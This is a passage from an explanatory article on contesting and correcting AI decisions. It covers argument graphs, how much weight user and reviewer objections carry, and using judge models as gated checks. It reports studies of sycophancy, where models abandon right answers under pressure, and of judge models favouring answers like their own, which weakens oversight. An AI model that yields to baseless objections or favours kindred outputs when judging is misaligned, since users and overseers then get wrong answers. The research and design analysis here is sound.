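| B's attacker (the closed builder) | −0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | tie |

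The argument about the road is the only one whose removal would make B win, so someone with time to check a single fact should check when the road opened. The argument about the builder is the next most useful to check, since removing it would leave A and B tied. The guidebook argument has a larger impact than the builder argument, but disproving it would only widen A's lead. Impact alone therefore isn't a good guide to what to check, and a system should also show whether each removal changes the winner.

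Removing links one at a time can also miss redundant reasons. If either of two independent arguments is enough to keep A ahead, removing only one of them changes nothing, and the decision looks more secure than it is. Jin and colleagues leave testing larger sets of changes to future work. They also note that the analysis explains how the system reached its decision but can't show whether the decision matches the outside world.

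### Corrections that carry over to later cases

A correction to the bridge graph applies only to that question, so if the system makes the same mistake about another bridge on the same road, someone has to correct it again. ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, builds its graphs before it sees any particular case, so that a correction can apply to all cases.

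The test case was treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A model read four sets of clinical guidelines, listed the treatments they mention, and built a general graph for each of nine common ones. Every argument in a graph has a condition, such as that the patient is at least 65. For each case, the model extracts the relevant facts from the description, and the system deletes the arguments whose conditions don't hold and scores the rest with DF-QuAD.

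The researchers tried a correction on the case of an 85-year-old in good general condition with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval rightly ranked a 40-gray course of radiotherapy first, with a score of 0.99. But it gave two unsuitable treatments, a 60-gray course and surgery, 0.51 each, above the 0.50 it gave a suitable drug, temozolomide.

In the graph for the 60-gray course, four arguments that this course suits patients in good condition outweighed two arguments that older patients usually do better with the shorter course. The researchers changed all six base scores.

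| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four supporters | 0.93, 0.92, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.75 each |
| Two attackers | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| Combined support | 0.9999 | 0.9961 |
| Combined attack | 0.9700 | 0.9970 |
| Score for the 60-gray course | 0.515 | 0.4995 |

By the formula, lowering only the scores of the four supporting arguments would have left the answer's score at 0.513, and raising only those of the two attacking arguments would have left it at 0.501. When an answer has several strong arguments on each side, each side's combined strength is close to 1, so even sizeable corrections barely change the result. The direction of the change was predictable here, but an objector who adjusted one or two scores might reasonably have felt ignored.

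Surgery needed a different kind of correction because its graph already contained the right arguments. The model had failed to identify a tumour in the thalamus as one that can't be removed safely. After the researchers added this to the description of the facts the model has to extract, the score for surgery fell from 0.51 to 0.02.

The two corrections together fixed every recommendation for this patient. They also raised the share of scores that matched the correct labels across all 360 invented patients from 80.1% to 87.8%. That is a large gain from correcting one case, but it shows what is possible more than what to expect, because the researchers knew the correct labels, which came from rules an oncologist had helped write, and deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with middling accuracy. Also, a score of 0.4995 counts as a match for "not recommended" only because the cut-off was 0.5.

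Mistakes in a general graph spread in the same way. The match rate ranged from 44.3% to 88.2% across sixteen versions of ArgEval, built on two fairly small open models. A comparison system that built new graphs for every patient stayed between 82.2% and 86.8%. The researchers think this is probably because any flaw in a general graph affects every later case. A bad correction would presumably do the same, so a change to a general graph needs to be tested on other cases before it takes effect. Such a test at least takes little compute, because ArgEval doesn't have to rebuild the graph each time. Even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as asking the model about each treatment directly.

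### Working back from the desired result

The ArgEval researchers chose their new scores by hand. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate changes that give an answer a chosen strength. The method changes the weights of links and leaves the base scores alone. A weight is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an argument's strength before it counts for or against something else. Changing a base score alters how far the system believes an argument, while changing a weight alters how relevant that argument is. For example, an objector might accept that the road was open by year A but doubt that this has much to do with the bridge.

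Changing the weights can only move A's strength between 0.42 and 0.92. The strength is highest when A's supporter has a weight of 1 and its attacker a weight of 0, and lowest when the weights are reversed. Yin and colleagues prove that every value in between is attainable. An objector who wants A's strength to be 0.30 therefore has to dispute a base score or add an argument.

To find suitable weights, their method increases each weight by 0.00001 and measures how much the answer's strength changes. It then adjusts all the weights in proportion to those effects and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. On randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, it reached the target every time, though it sometimes needed a new starting point. It also succeeded on much denser graphs with up to 904 links. The targets in the smaller graphs were halfway between the lowest and highest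 attainable values, and none of the graphs came from a real decision or user complaint. As with the contestability properties, Yin and colleagues offer no guarantee about the direction of an effect when a link reaches the answer by more than one path.

A method that starts from the desired result can justify almost any answer within range, including a wrong one, so it is more useful for showing what someone would have to believe to reach that result. In the bridge graph, B overtakes A if the weight of the road's link falls below 0.5 and nothing else changes. A person can then consider whether the link should have less than half its present weight, which is much narrower than the question of when the bridge opened. Yin and colleagues address the corresponding problem for base scores in separate work from 2024.

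### The model's guesses inside the graph

All these calculations start from base scores, which a language model supplies in all three systems. Freedman and colleagues ask the model for a number. ArgEval does the same, because an earlier comparison found that this worked better than more complicated methods. The scores depend a good deal on how the prompt is worded. In a pilot with two models, Freedman and colleagues kept the prompt that generates arguments fixed and changed only the one that asks for scores, and average accuracy rose from 59.1% to 67.5%.

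An answer's base score, set before any arguments are counted, often matters most. If the model had given year A a base score of 0.95, cutting the road, the only stated reason for A, would have left A at 0.665, still ahead of B's 0.64. The objection would have failed because of a base score for which the model gave no reason.

A designer can prevent this by starting every answer at 0.5, so that only the arguments count. Freedman and colleagues tested both options. Their results for GPT-4o mini, with one argument on each side, show the drawback this can have. The three sets contain claims about common misconceptions, claims that require several steps of reasoning, and medical claims.

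| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in the claim, no arguments | 79% | 74% | 71% |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| Arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 81% | 74% | 71% |

The arguments added two points of accuracy on the first set and none on the other two. Almost all of the accuracy came from the model's unexplained confidence in the claim, which is the hardest part of the graph to contest.

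ArgEval found the opposite. In its most accurate version, the treatments started at 0.5, and letting the model score them first lowered the match rate from 88.2% to 76.9%. The researchers suggest that a treatment can look good in general and still be wrong for a particular patient. ArgEval's arguments may also have been better, since they came from clinical guidelines, while those in the earlier experiments came from the model's memory. A neutral starting score seems worth trying when the arguments draw on documents. Otherwise the designer has to choose between accuracy and reasons that determine the decision, and should at least show users the answer's base score and let them change it.

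A related objection is that the graph may not reflect how the model reached its view. Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful, and they are for the last step, because the formula uses only the numbers in the graph. But the model may have favoured year A because the date appeared often in its training text, and produced the argument about the road only when prompted for one. The graph would then explain the system's decision but not the model's belief. That may not matter much for correcting this one decision, since changing the graph changes the answer either way. But the belief stays in the model, which may give a different reason for year A when the system builds its next graph about the bridge.

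## Taking a correction from a person

An argument graph responds the same way to mistaken and sound corrections, so the system needs another way to decide which ones to act on. When a correction comes from a person, that decision depends largely on what they supply. Someone who reads that the bridge opened in year A may make a bare objection, such as "I don't think that's right". They may give a reason, such as that the road on the far bank opened too late to support year A, or supply evidence, such as the dated notice of the road's opening.

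When a person objects without giving a reason or evidence, the system can check only how often that person has been right before. A reason shows which argument may be wrong, but it remains an unverified claim until someone checks it. Evidence, such as a notice about a road, can justify changing the answer once someone has confirmed that the notice is genuine and refers to the right road.

### How much a bare objection is worth

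An objection is informative only if people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. The odds that an answer is wrong are the chance that it is wrong divided by the chance that it is right, and

odds after an objection = odds before × (objection rate for wrong answers ÷ objection rate for right answers).

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) gives rough estimates of how often people object when an assistant is wrong and when it is right. The study examined real conversations in which an assistant disputed a position the user had stated. Among users who replied, 23.8% pushed back when a judge model considered the assistant wrong, and 19.3% did so when it considered the assistant right. An objection therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant is wrong by only 1.23. If 10% of a system's answers are wrong, an objection to an answer raises the chance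 that it is wrong from 10% to 12%. A second judge model, on a smaller sample, gave rates of 26.6% and 13.8%, which would raise the chance to 18%.

Neither figure is precise, because the two judge models agreed only moderately about when the assistant was right. Users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that disputed their position but only 8.2% of replies that endorsed it, so they seem to have reacted more to being contradicted than to the assistant being wrong. An objection from someone who knows the subject could be far more useful.

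A person who has objected once will probably object again whether or not they are right, so the likelihood ratio for the second objection is close to one. A system that multiplied the odds of error by 1.23 for each repetition would raise its estimated chance of error from 10% to 47% after ten repetitions, with almost no new evidence. A second person who reached the same view independently would add evidence.

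Designers who test with simulated users may overestimate how reliably a user's objection indicates that the assistant is wrong. In Huang's study, a GPT model playing the user objected to 48.8% of the assistant's wrong challenges and 21.1% of its right ones, a much sharper distinction than real people made.

### How models respond to objections

Language models have often given bare objections far more weight than this. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to adopt a user's view even when it is wrong. In an early measurement, *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on questions from seven classification tasks, then challenged their answers without giving any information. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by about 17 points on average. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while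 "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9.

Those models are old now, and the experiment limited each reply to 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that such a limit can determine whether a user's doubt raises or lowers accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and a user then doubted each answer. With at most 96 tokens for its reply, the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. With at most 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 13.6% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

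The gain doesn't show that the objection helped. Lee read the model's first answer from the probabilities of the four options, before the model had written any reasoning. Its longer reply to the objection was therefore also its first chance to work through the question. A fairer comparison would let the model reason at length before anyone objects.

Long reasoning also helps less with questions that depend on recall. In *Not One Belief* (2026), which covers short factual questions, empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Two very small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gave up 42% to 43% of their right answers and fixed only 12.5% to 14% of their wrong ones.

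Newer and larger models are much better at resisting wrong corrections on facts they know. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a user push the same wrong answer three times in a row. With extended reasoning switched off, eight current models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts. They adopted it in 29.7% of conversations about logic puzzles where refuting it required combining at least four clues, and in 48.0% where it required 12 or 16.

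Most of those concessions came on puzzles the models usually got wrong. The models gave in on 35.5% of conversations about these puzzles and 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually got right. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated the test with maximum reasoning. They solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted the wrong answer to any of them.

The opening year of an obscure bridge is harder to protect from a wrong correction, because a model can't work it out by reasoning. The study's closest case is probably its questions about quantities that nobody has measured. On these questions, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never asserted the user's number, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations. On questions with known answers, the user always pushed a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every correction would have scored perfectly.

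Persistence had little effect. Of the concessions that remained at the end of a conversation, 84% first appeared after the first push. Plain repetition led to adoption in 15.0% of conversations, and adding emotional appeals or fallacious arguments did not raise that figure. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also reports that repeated challenges were the least effective pressure on all three models it tested, but emotional appeals worked best on one of them, a Llama model.

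*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) put 60 models through conversations in which a user became more insistent over four turns, and found that newer models gave way less. Only two of the nine scenarios were factual disputes, though. Most of the others involved requests such as writing a false doctor's note. An earlier benchmark, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), also found less sycophancy in larger models and in those built for reasoning.

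Very different behaviour can produce the same rate of changed answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models and compared each reply with one from the same conversation without the objection, since some answers change whenever a model answers again. On arithmetic problems, most polite objections led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to show its calculations in 70% to 91% of replies, up from 15% without an objection. At least 84.6% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating. When the user stated a contrary opinion fairly confidently, Haiku abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

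On moral questions, how much a model gave way to a stated opinion did not predict how much it gave way to a bare challenge; the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. A designer therefore has to test with the kind of objection that users will make.

A model's confidence in its first answer only partly protects that answer from a person's objection. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models, which have only learned to continue text, showed little tendency to drop an answer under objection, but every checkpoint with further training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of. But on moral questions, a contrary opinion moved the frontier models in Huang and Zhang's study about 40 points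 more when the models' own answers were already split.

### Responding to reasons and evidence

A good reason should move a model more than a bare objection does, but a bad reason can too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on exercises after giving them a wrong suggestion. Performance fell by 34% in relative terms when the suggestion came with a justification taken from a model's own earlier wrong answer, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. Anyone can now get a fluent justification from a chatbot in seconds, so a well-written reason doesn't show that the person knows the subject, and the system has to check whether the reason is true.

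A model may also abandon evidence it already has. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models had complete evidence for the correct answer while a user insisted on a wrong one. The user's insistence lowered accuracy by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for gpt-oss. Of the 67 correct answers that gpt-oss lost, it replaced 19 with the user's answer and declined to answer in 34 cases, so counting only agreement with the user would miss most of the lost answers.

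The opposite fault is ignoring a valid correction. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both faults in four small open models on four sets of questions. When a model answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer, either on its own or presented as what the user thought.

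| Model | Gave up right answers after an objection | Corrected wrong answers after a reference note | Corrected wrong answers after the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers after an empty objection more often than they corrected wrong ones after seeing evidence. Qwen3-8B resisted objections best but made the least use of the notes. All four models accepted a note less often when it appeared as the user's own claim. A system that receives a document from a user should therefore check the document's source and give it to the model without the user's opinion.

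Training a model to resist objections can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. Ma and colleagues trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies, a method called direct preference optimisation. On a fact-checking task, teaching Llama-3.1-8B only to resist objections cut the rate at which it gave up right answers by 32.9 points, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after reading a reference note by 53.7 points. When the model was trained on examples of both behaviours, the rate at which it gave up right answers on that task fell by 26.4 points, and its use of the notes improved by 0.9 points.

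Even so, combined training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 pairings of model and question set. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the two behaviours involve substantially overlapping parts of the network.

Lee found a similar problem when adjusting the internal activity of Qwen3-4B directly. One adjustment cut the rate at which the model abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same. The model could not reason before answering in that test, and Lee found signs that the two behaviours separate when it can. Telling the model to keep its answer unless it had a reason to change made no clear difference when replies were short.

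Even writing out reasons can make a wrong answer harder to correct. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic answers with prepared ones. When challenged, the model was less likely to change a wrong answer that came with a full but faulty derivation than the same answer stated alone, by 29 points under one kind of challenge and 41 under another. The effect was less clear on new problems and with Haiku. Still, a system that asks a model to reconsider might do better to leave out the old derivation, much as Tyen and colleagues cut off each solution before its first mistake.

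It is probably safest not to let the model decide how much an objection counts. With an argument graph, the system can record an objection such as "I don't think that's right" without changing any scores. Only changing a particular argument or adding a new one then affects the answer.

### What should overturn a decision

Somebody still has to decide whether to accept the change, and work on decisions such as loan refusals suggests how to think about it. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways such a decision can be wrong. It can be wrong about the case itself, as when a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, or about what the recorded facts warrant. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. If an applicant's file warrants an estimate of 85% but the model gives 70%, the refusal is wrong by the lender's own rule, even if the applicant would later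 have defaulted.

They rank two weaker findings below these. One is that the model would decide wrongly about someone similar, and the other is only that its estimates for someone similar are off. Neither is enough to overturn the decision, because nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere.

An error in the record is much stronger grounds for correcting a decision. If the file understates an applicant's income and the correct figure changes the model's output, the lender must either reverse the refusal or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. The wrong date for the road on the far bank is this kind of error. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data used about them and try other inputs, and say that European data protection law arguably already gives them these rights.

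Evidence that the system never considered can also show that the decision misjudged the case itself. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. For the bridge, the evidence might be the council's minutes recording the opening.

Freiesleben and colleagues also use disagreement between models to estimate a minimum chance of error. Suppose three of ten equally well-supported models would approve the loan and seven would refuse it. The recorded facts warrant only one decision, so either the three or the seven are wrong, and a model picked at random has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong. This minimum cannot exceed 50%, because it is the share of the smaller group. Disagreement is therefore a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it.

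Huang and Grote (2026) state in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that information can be strong enough to trigger a review without being strong enough to overturn the decision. They apply the lower standard to counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the result, such as "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income".

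Sometimes one such statement, for example that an applicant would have got an interview had they been white, is enough to demand a review. Often the person has to add other information. Huang and Grote imagine a model that labels a vegan patient as at high risk of chronic fatigue, but wouldn't have done so if the patient ate a different diet. That pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But this patient has thalassemia, which tends to cause too much iron in the body, so there is good reason to think the pattern doesn't apply.

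Counterfactuals reveal an error in the record only by luck, so it is easier to show people the record and ask whether it is correct. Many counterfactuals are also true of any one decision, so an institution can choose one that gives the person nothing to dispute. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Privacy limits the number of questions, because enough answers could reveal sensitive data or let someone reconstruct the model. An argument graph about a bridge carries little of that risk, so objectors can try as many changes as they like.

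A person can correct a system with a bare objection, a reason or evidence. The same two standards suit all three, one for checking the answer and one for changing it. A bare objection might prompt a quick check, such as searching for a disputed date. If the person gives a reason, the system should check the argument it disputes. The answer should change only if that check supports the reason, or if the person has supplied evidence that outweighs the system's case for its answer.

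### Getting a useful judgment from a reviewer

A designer can also ask for a person's judgment instead of waiting for someone to complain. The reliability of that judgment depends heavily on the kind of case. In a study by Tyen and colleagues, people who looked for mistakes in puzzle solutions agreed with each other almost perfectly. In Parikh's study, three people labelled how models behaved under pressure, and their agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

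Reviewers may be least reliable on the cases they are most likely to receive. Yang and colleagues had three people check the labels that two judge models had given to replies. Where the models agreed, the majority label from the people matched theirs in 118 of 120 cases. On 60 replies where the models disagreed, the majority sided with one model 29 times and the other 27 times, and the people agreed much less with one another. These people were labelling conversations rather than settling facts, but a system that sends people only the cases where its models disagree could well face the same problem.

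A system should keep a record of each reviewer's accuracy on each kind of case. Suppose the system is right about bridge dates 90% of the time, a reviewer is right 80% of the time, there are only two possible answers, and the two make mistakes independently. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 26 on average, and the system will be right on 18 of those. Always accepting the reviewer's answer would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. If the reviewer were right 95% of the time, the same rule would raise it to 95%.

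The reviewer should also give an answer and a reason before seeing the model's. If the 80% reviewer independently arrives at year A, the chance that A is right rises from 90% to 97%. If the reviewer reads the system's case for A and simply accepts it, the chance stays at 90%, but the recorded agreement looks the same. A user who objects after reading the answer can't give an independent judgment, so the system would have to ask someone else for one.

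The reviewer can then correct a specific argument in the graph instead of voting on the verdict. A vote for year B gives the next person nothing to check, but if the reviewer lowers the score of the argument about the road, anyone can see whether that change alone is enough to make B win, and can look up when the road opened. If the reviewer disagrees with the verdict but finds nothing wrong in the graph, the system should ask for the missing argument and its source. If the reviewer can't supply one, the system should give the objection only as much weight as that reviewer's record supports.

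## Taking a correction from another model

A second model can check every answer a system gives, which would take a human reviewer far too much time. This judge model either answers the question itself or chooses among the answers the system considered. In the bridge example, the judge might prefer year B when the system says year A, and the designer has to decide how much the judge's preference should count.

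### Always deferring to the judge

The simplest rule is to use the judge's answer whenever it differs from the system's. The final answer is then always the judge's, so

change in accuracy = judge's accuracy − system's accuracy.

This holds however the two models' errors are related. The number of helpful flips is the number of questions the judge gets right minus the number both models get right. The number of harmful flips is the number the system gets right minus the number both get right. The number both get right depends on how much their errors overlap, but subtracting harmful flips from helpful ones cancels it, leaving the number the judge gets right minus the number the system gets right.

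If a system that is right 80% of the time always adopts the answers of a judge that is right 75% of the time, its accuracy falls by five points, even if the two make completely different mistakes. If the judge is clearly more accurate on the system's questions, the designer could have the judge answer them in the first place.

### How shared errors limit a gate

A weaker judge can still help if a gate accepts only some of its corrections. How much it helps depends on how many questions the system and the judge both get wrong. Suppose the system answers 800 of 1,000 two-choice questions correctly and the judge answers 750 correctly.

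| | Independent errors | 150 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 700 |
| Only the judge right (possible helpful flips) | 150 | 50 |
| Only the system right (possible harmful flips) | 200 | 100 |
| Both wrong (shared errors) | 50 | 150 |
| Change from always deferring | −50 | −50 |
| Change from a gate that accepts 60% of helpful and 20% of harmful flips | +50 | +10 |

With independent errors, the gate lets through 90 helpful flips and 40 harmful ones, a gain of 50 right answers. With 150 shared errors, an equally selective gate lets through 30 and 20, a gain of 10. Even a perfect gate could gain no more than 50 with these shared errors, compared with 150 when errors are independent. To produce any net gain, the gate must accept helpful flips at more than twice the rate of harmful ones, up from 1.33 times.

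The remaining errors are also harder to find. With only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree, so the gate is not triggered. When errors are independent, the models agree on 650 questions and are wrong on 7.7% of them. With 150 shared errors, they agree on 850 and are wrong on 17.6%. A designer who looked only at how often the judge objects might think the second pair works better, because it disagrees on 150 questions instead of 350.

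### How often models make the same mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors, then

shared error rate = *e*₁ × *e*₂ + *r* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)) × √(*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the example, 150 shared errors correspond to a correlation of 0.58.

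That is high but not unrealistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs and averaged 0.39. The difficulty of some questions explains little of this overlap, because the average correlation fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree. In the 1,000-question example, a correlation of 0.39 would mean about 118 shared errors, and the gate would gain 23 answers.

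When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't help, but the disagreement can prompt someone to look up the answer. However, models that are both wrong often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On Helm, which covered 71 models, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among the models that failed a question, often because one wrong option looked attractive.

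Using more accurate models doesn't solve this problem, because their mistakes tend to be more alike. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. Having the same maker was associated with 2 more points of agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy was associated with 5 or 6 more. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. A more accurate pair still makes fewer mistakes in total, but disagreement between the two models reveals a smaller share of them.

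Studies from 2026 mostly also found correlated errors in numerical answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 when small models made rough estimates of quantities. These figures describe the size and direction of errors, so they aren't directly comparable with Kohli's. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, Claude's and Gemini's deviation scores on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. The overlap in errors therefore has to be measured for the particular pair of models and task.

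Fully measuring the errors two models share requires questions with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some of these errors without them. The designer takes two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as that the bridge opened in year A and that it opened in year B, and asks each model about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they must both have accepted the false one, even though nobody knows which year is right.

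This check gives only a minimum for the number of false claims and can miss many of them. If two models both accept year A and reject year B, the check gives the same result whether A is right or wrong. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims false.

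### Judges that favour familiar answers

Those measurements mostly come from models that answered separately. A judge that reads another model's answer may also accept it because it resembles what the judge would have written. This effect is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answer may be choosing the better one.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different judges rank the same answer to a medical question. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the bias seems to come more from the text itself than from the model's name.

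*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared model judges with people and with six unrelated models, and most of the judges favoured answers from their own model or family more than either group did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every judge it tested on tasks involving images, though little in GPT-4o. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, the more recent models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.

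Choosing a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After they controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%.

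Favouritism does not explain all of this. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that mark an answer correct when it matches their own. These judges overrated weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers they shared, and underrated stronger models, because they rejected right answers they had missed. In guarded correction, a judge weaker than the system will therefore often object to right answers, and the gate has to block those objections. Errors that the two models share never reach the gate, because the judge does not object to them.

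### How independent ARGORA's judge is

ARGORA's judge is separate from the scoring only in that it doesn't see the argument graph; the same model gave the arguments their base scores. Jin and colleagues also have that model pick out the key elements of the question, select the experts and write their prompts before the discussion starts. The graph and the judge's verdict both depend on that discussion, so a false statement in it can make both wrong.

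Across seven sets of questions, the judge's answer differed from the graph's on only 136 of 2,454 questions, or 5.5%. The accuracy figures imply that the graph was wrong on about 758. Even if all 136 disagreements were on questions the graph got wrong, the judge would have given the same answer as the graph on about 622 of the 758, or 82%.

Part of the reason is that the judge can only choose among the experts' proposals. On 1,819 questions, all the proposals gave the same answer, so the judge had no other answer to choose. On the remaining 635, it disagreed with the graph 21% of the time. A separate model that matched the graph's accuracy on each set of questions, made errors unrelated to the graph's and could give any answer would have disagreed with the graph on more than a third of all the questions.

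ARGORA's judge can therefore provide a second reading of the experts' arguments, but its agreement is little evidence that the answer is true. A stronger judge, or one from another model family, might produce more objections, and more useful ones. The benchmark experiments can't show whether it would, because they used either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini throughout, both small models.

### Choosing a judge from a different family

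The most obvious improvement is to use a judge from a different model family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if one model kept producing answers until another accepted one. The gain was largest when the two models came from different families and smallest when a model checked its own work. Judges accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Training models to reason made them worse at checking their own answers but better at checking answers from other families.

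Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They studied 15 open models using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounts for only about half of this overlap, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong.

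The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Lu and colleagues studied judges that read another model's solution, where a bias toward familiar reasoning can do harm. In the experiments with probes, each model assessed fixed claims by itself, so shared errors were the only remaining problem.

Applying those correlations to the 1,000-question example shows how much the judge's accuracy matters. As before, the system answers 800 questions correctly, and the gate accepts 60% of helpful flips and 20% of harmful ones.

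| Judge | Correlation of errors | Shared errors | Gain from the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate, same family | 0.36 | 112 | 25 |
| 75% accurate, different family | 0.26 | 95 | 32 |
| 85% accurate, same family | 0.36 | 81 | 58 |

Changing the judge's model family gains 7 more answers, while raising its accuracy by ten points gains 33 more. A more accurate judge's errors might overlap more with the system's, as Kim and colleagues found, but even with a correlation of 0.58 it would gain 45. A designer shouldn't accept a much weaker judge just because it comes from another company.

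A model's family name is also only a rough guide to which other models it behaves like. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. In the study of rough estimates, there was no detectable difference between how alike models from the same family were and how alike models from different families were.

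*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to compare candidate models directly. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than apart, since text with shared patterns compresses better. They then removed the part that answer length and the characters used would explain. On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often, even after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

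The average correlation was a modest −0.22, so this measure can help a designer shortlist judges but can't predict how many errors a pair will share. The designer can count those errors directly on a few hundred of the system's own questions with known answers.

### Hiding the first answer

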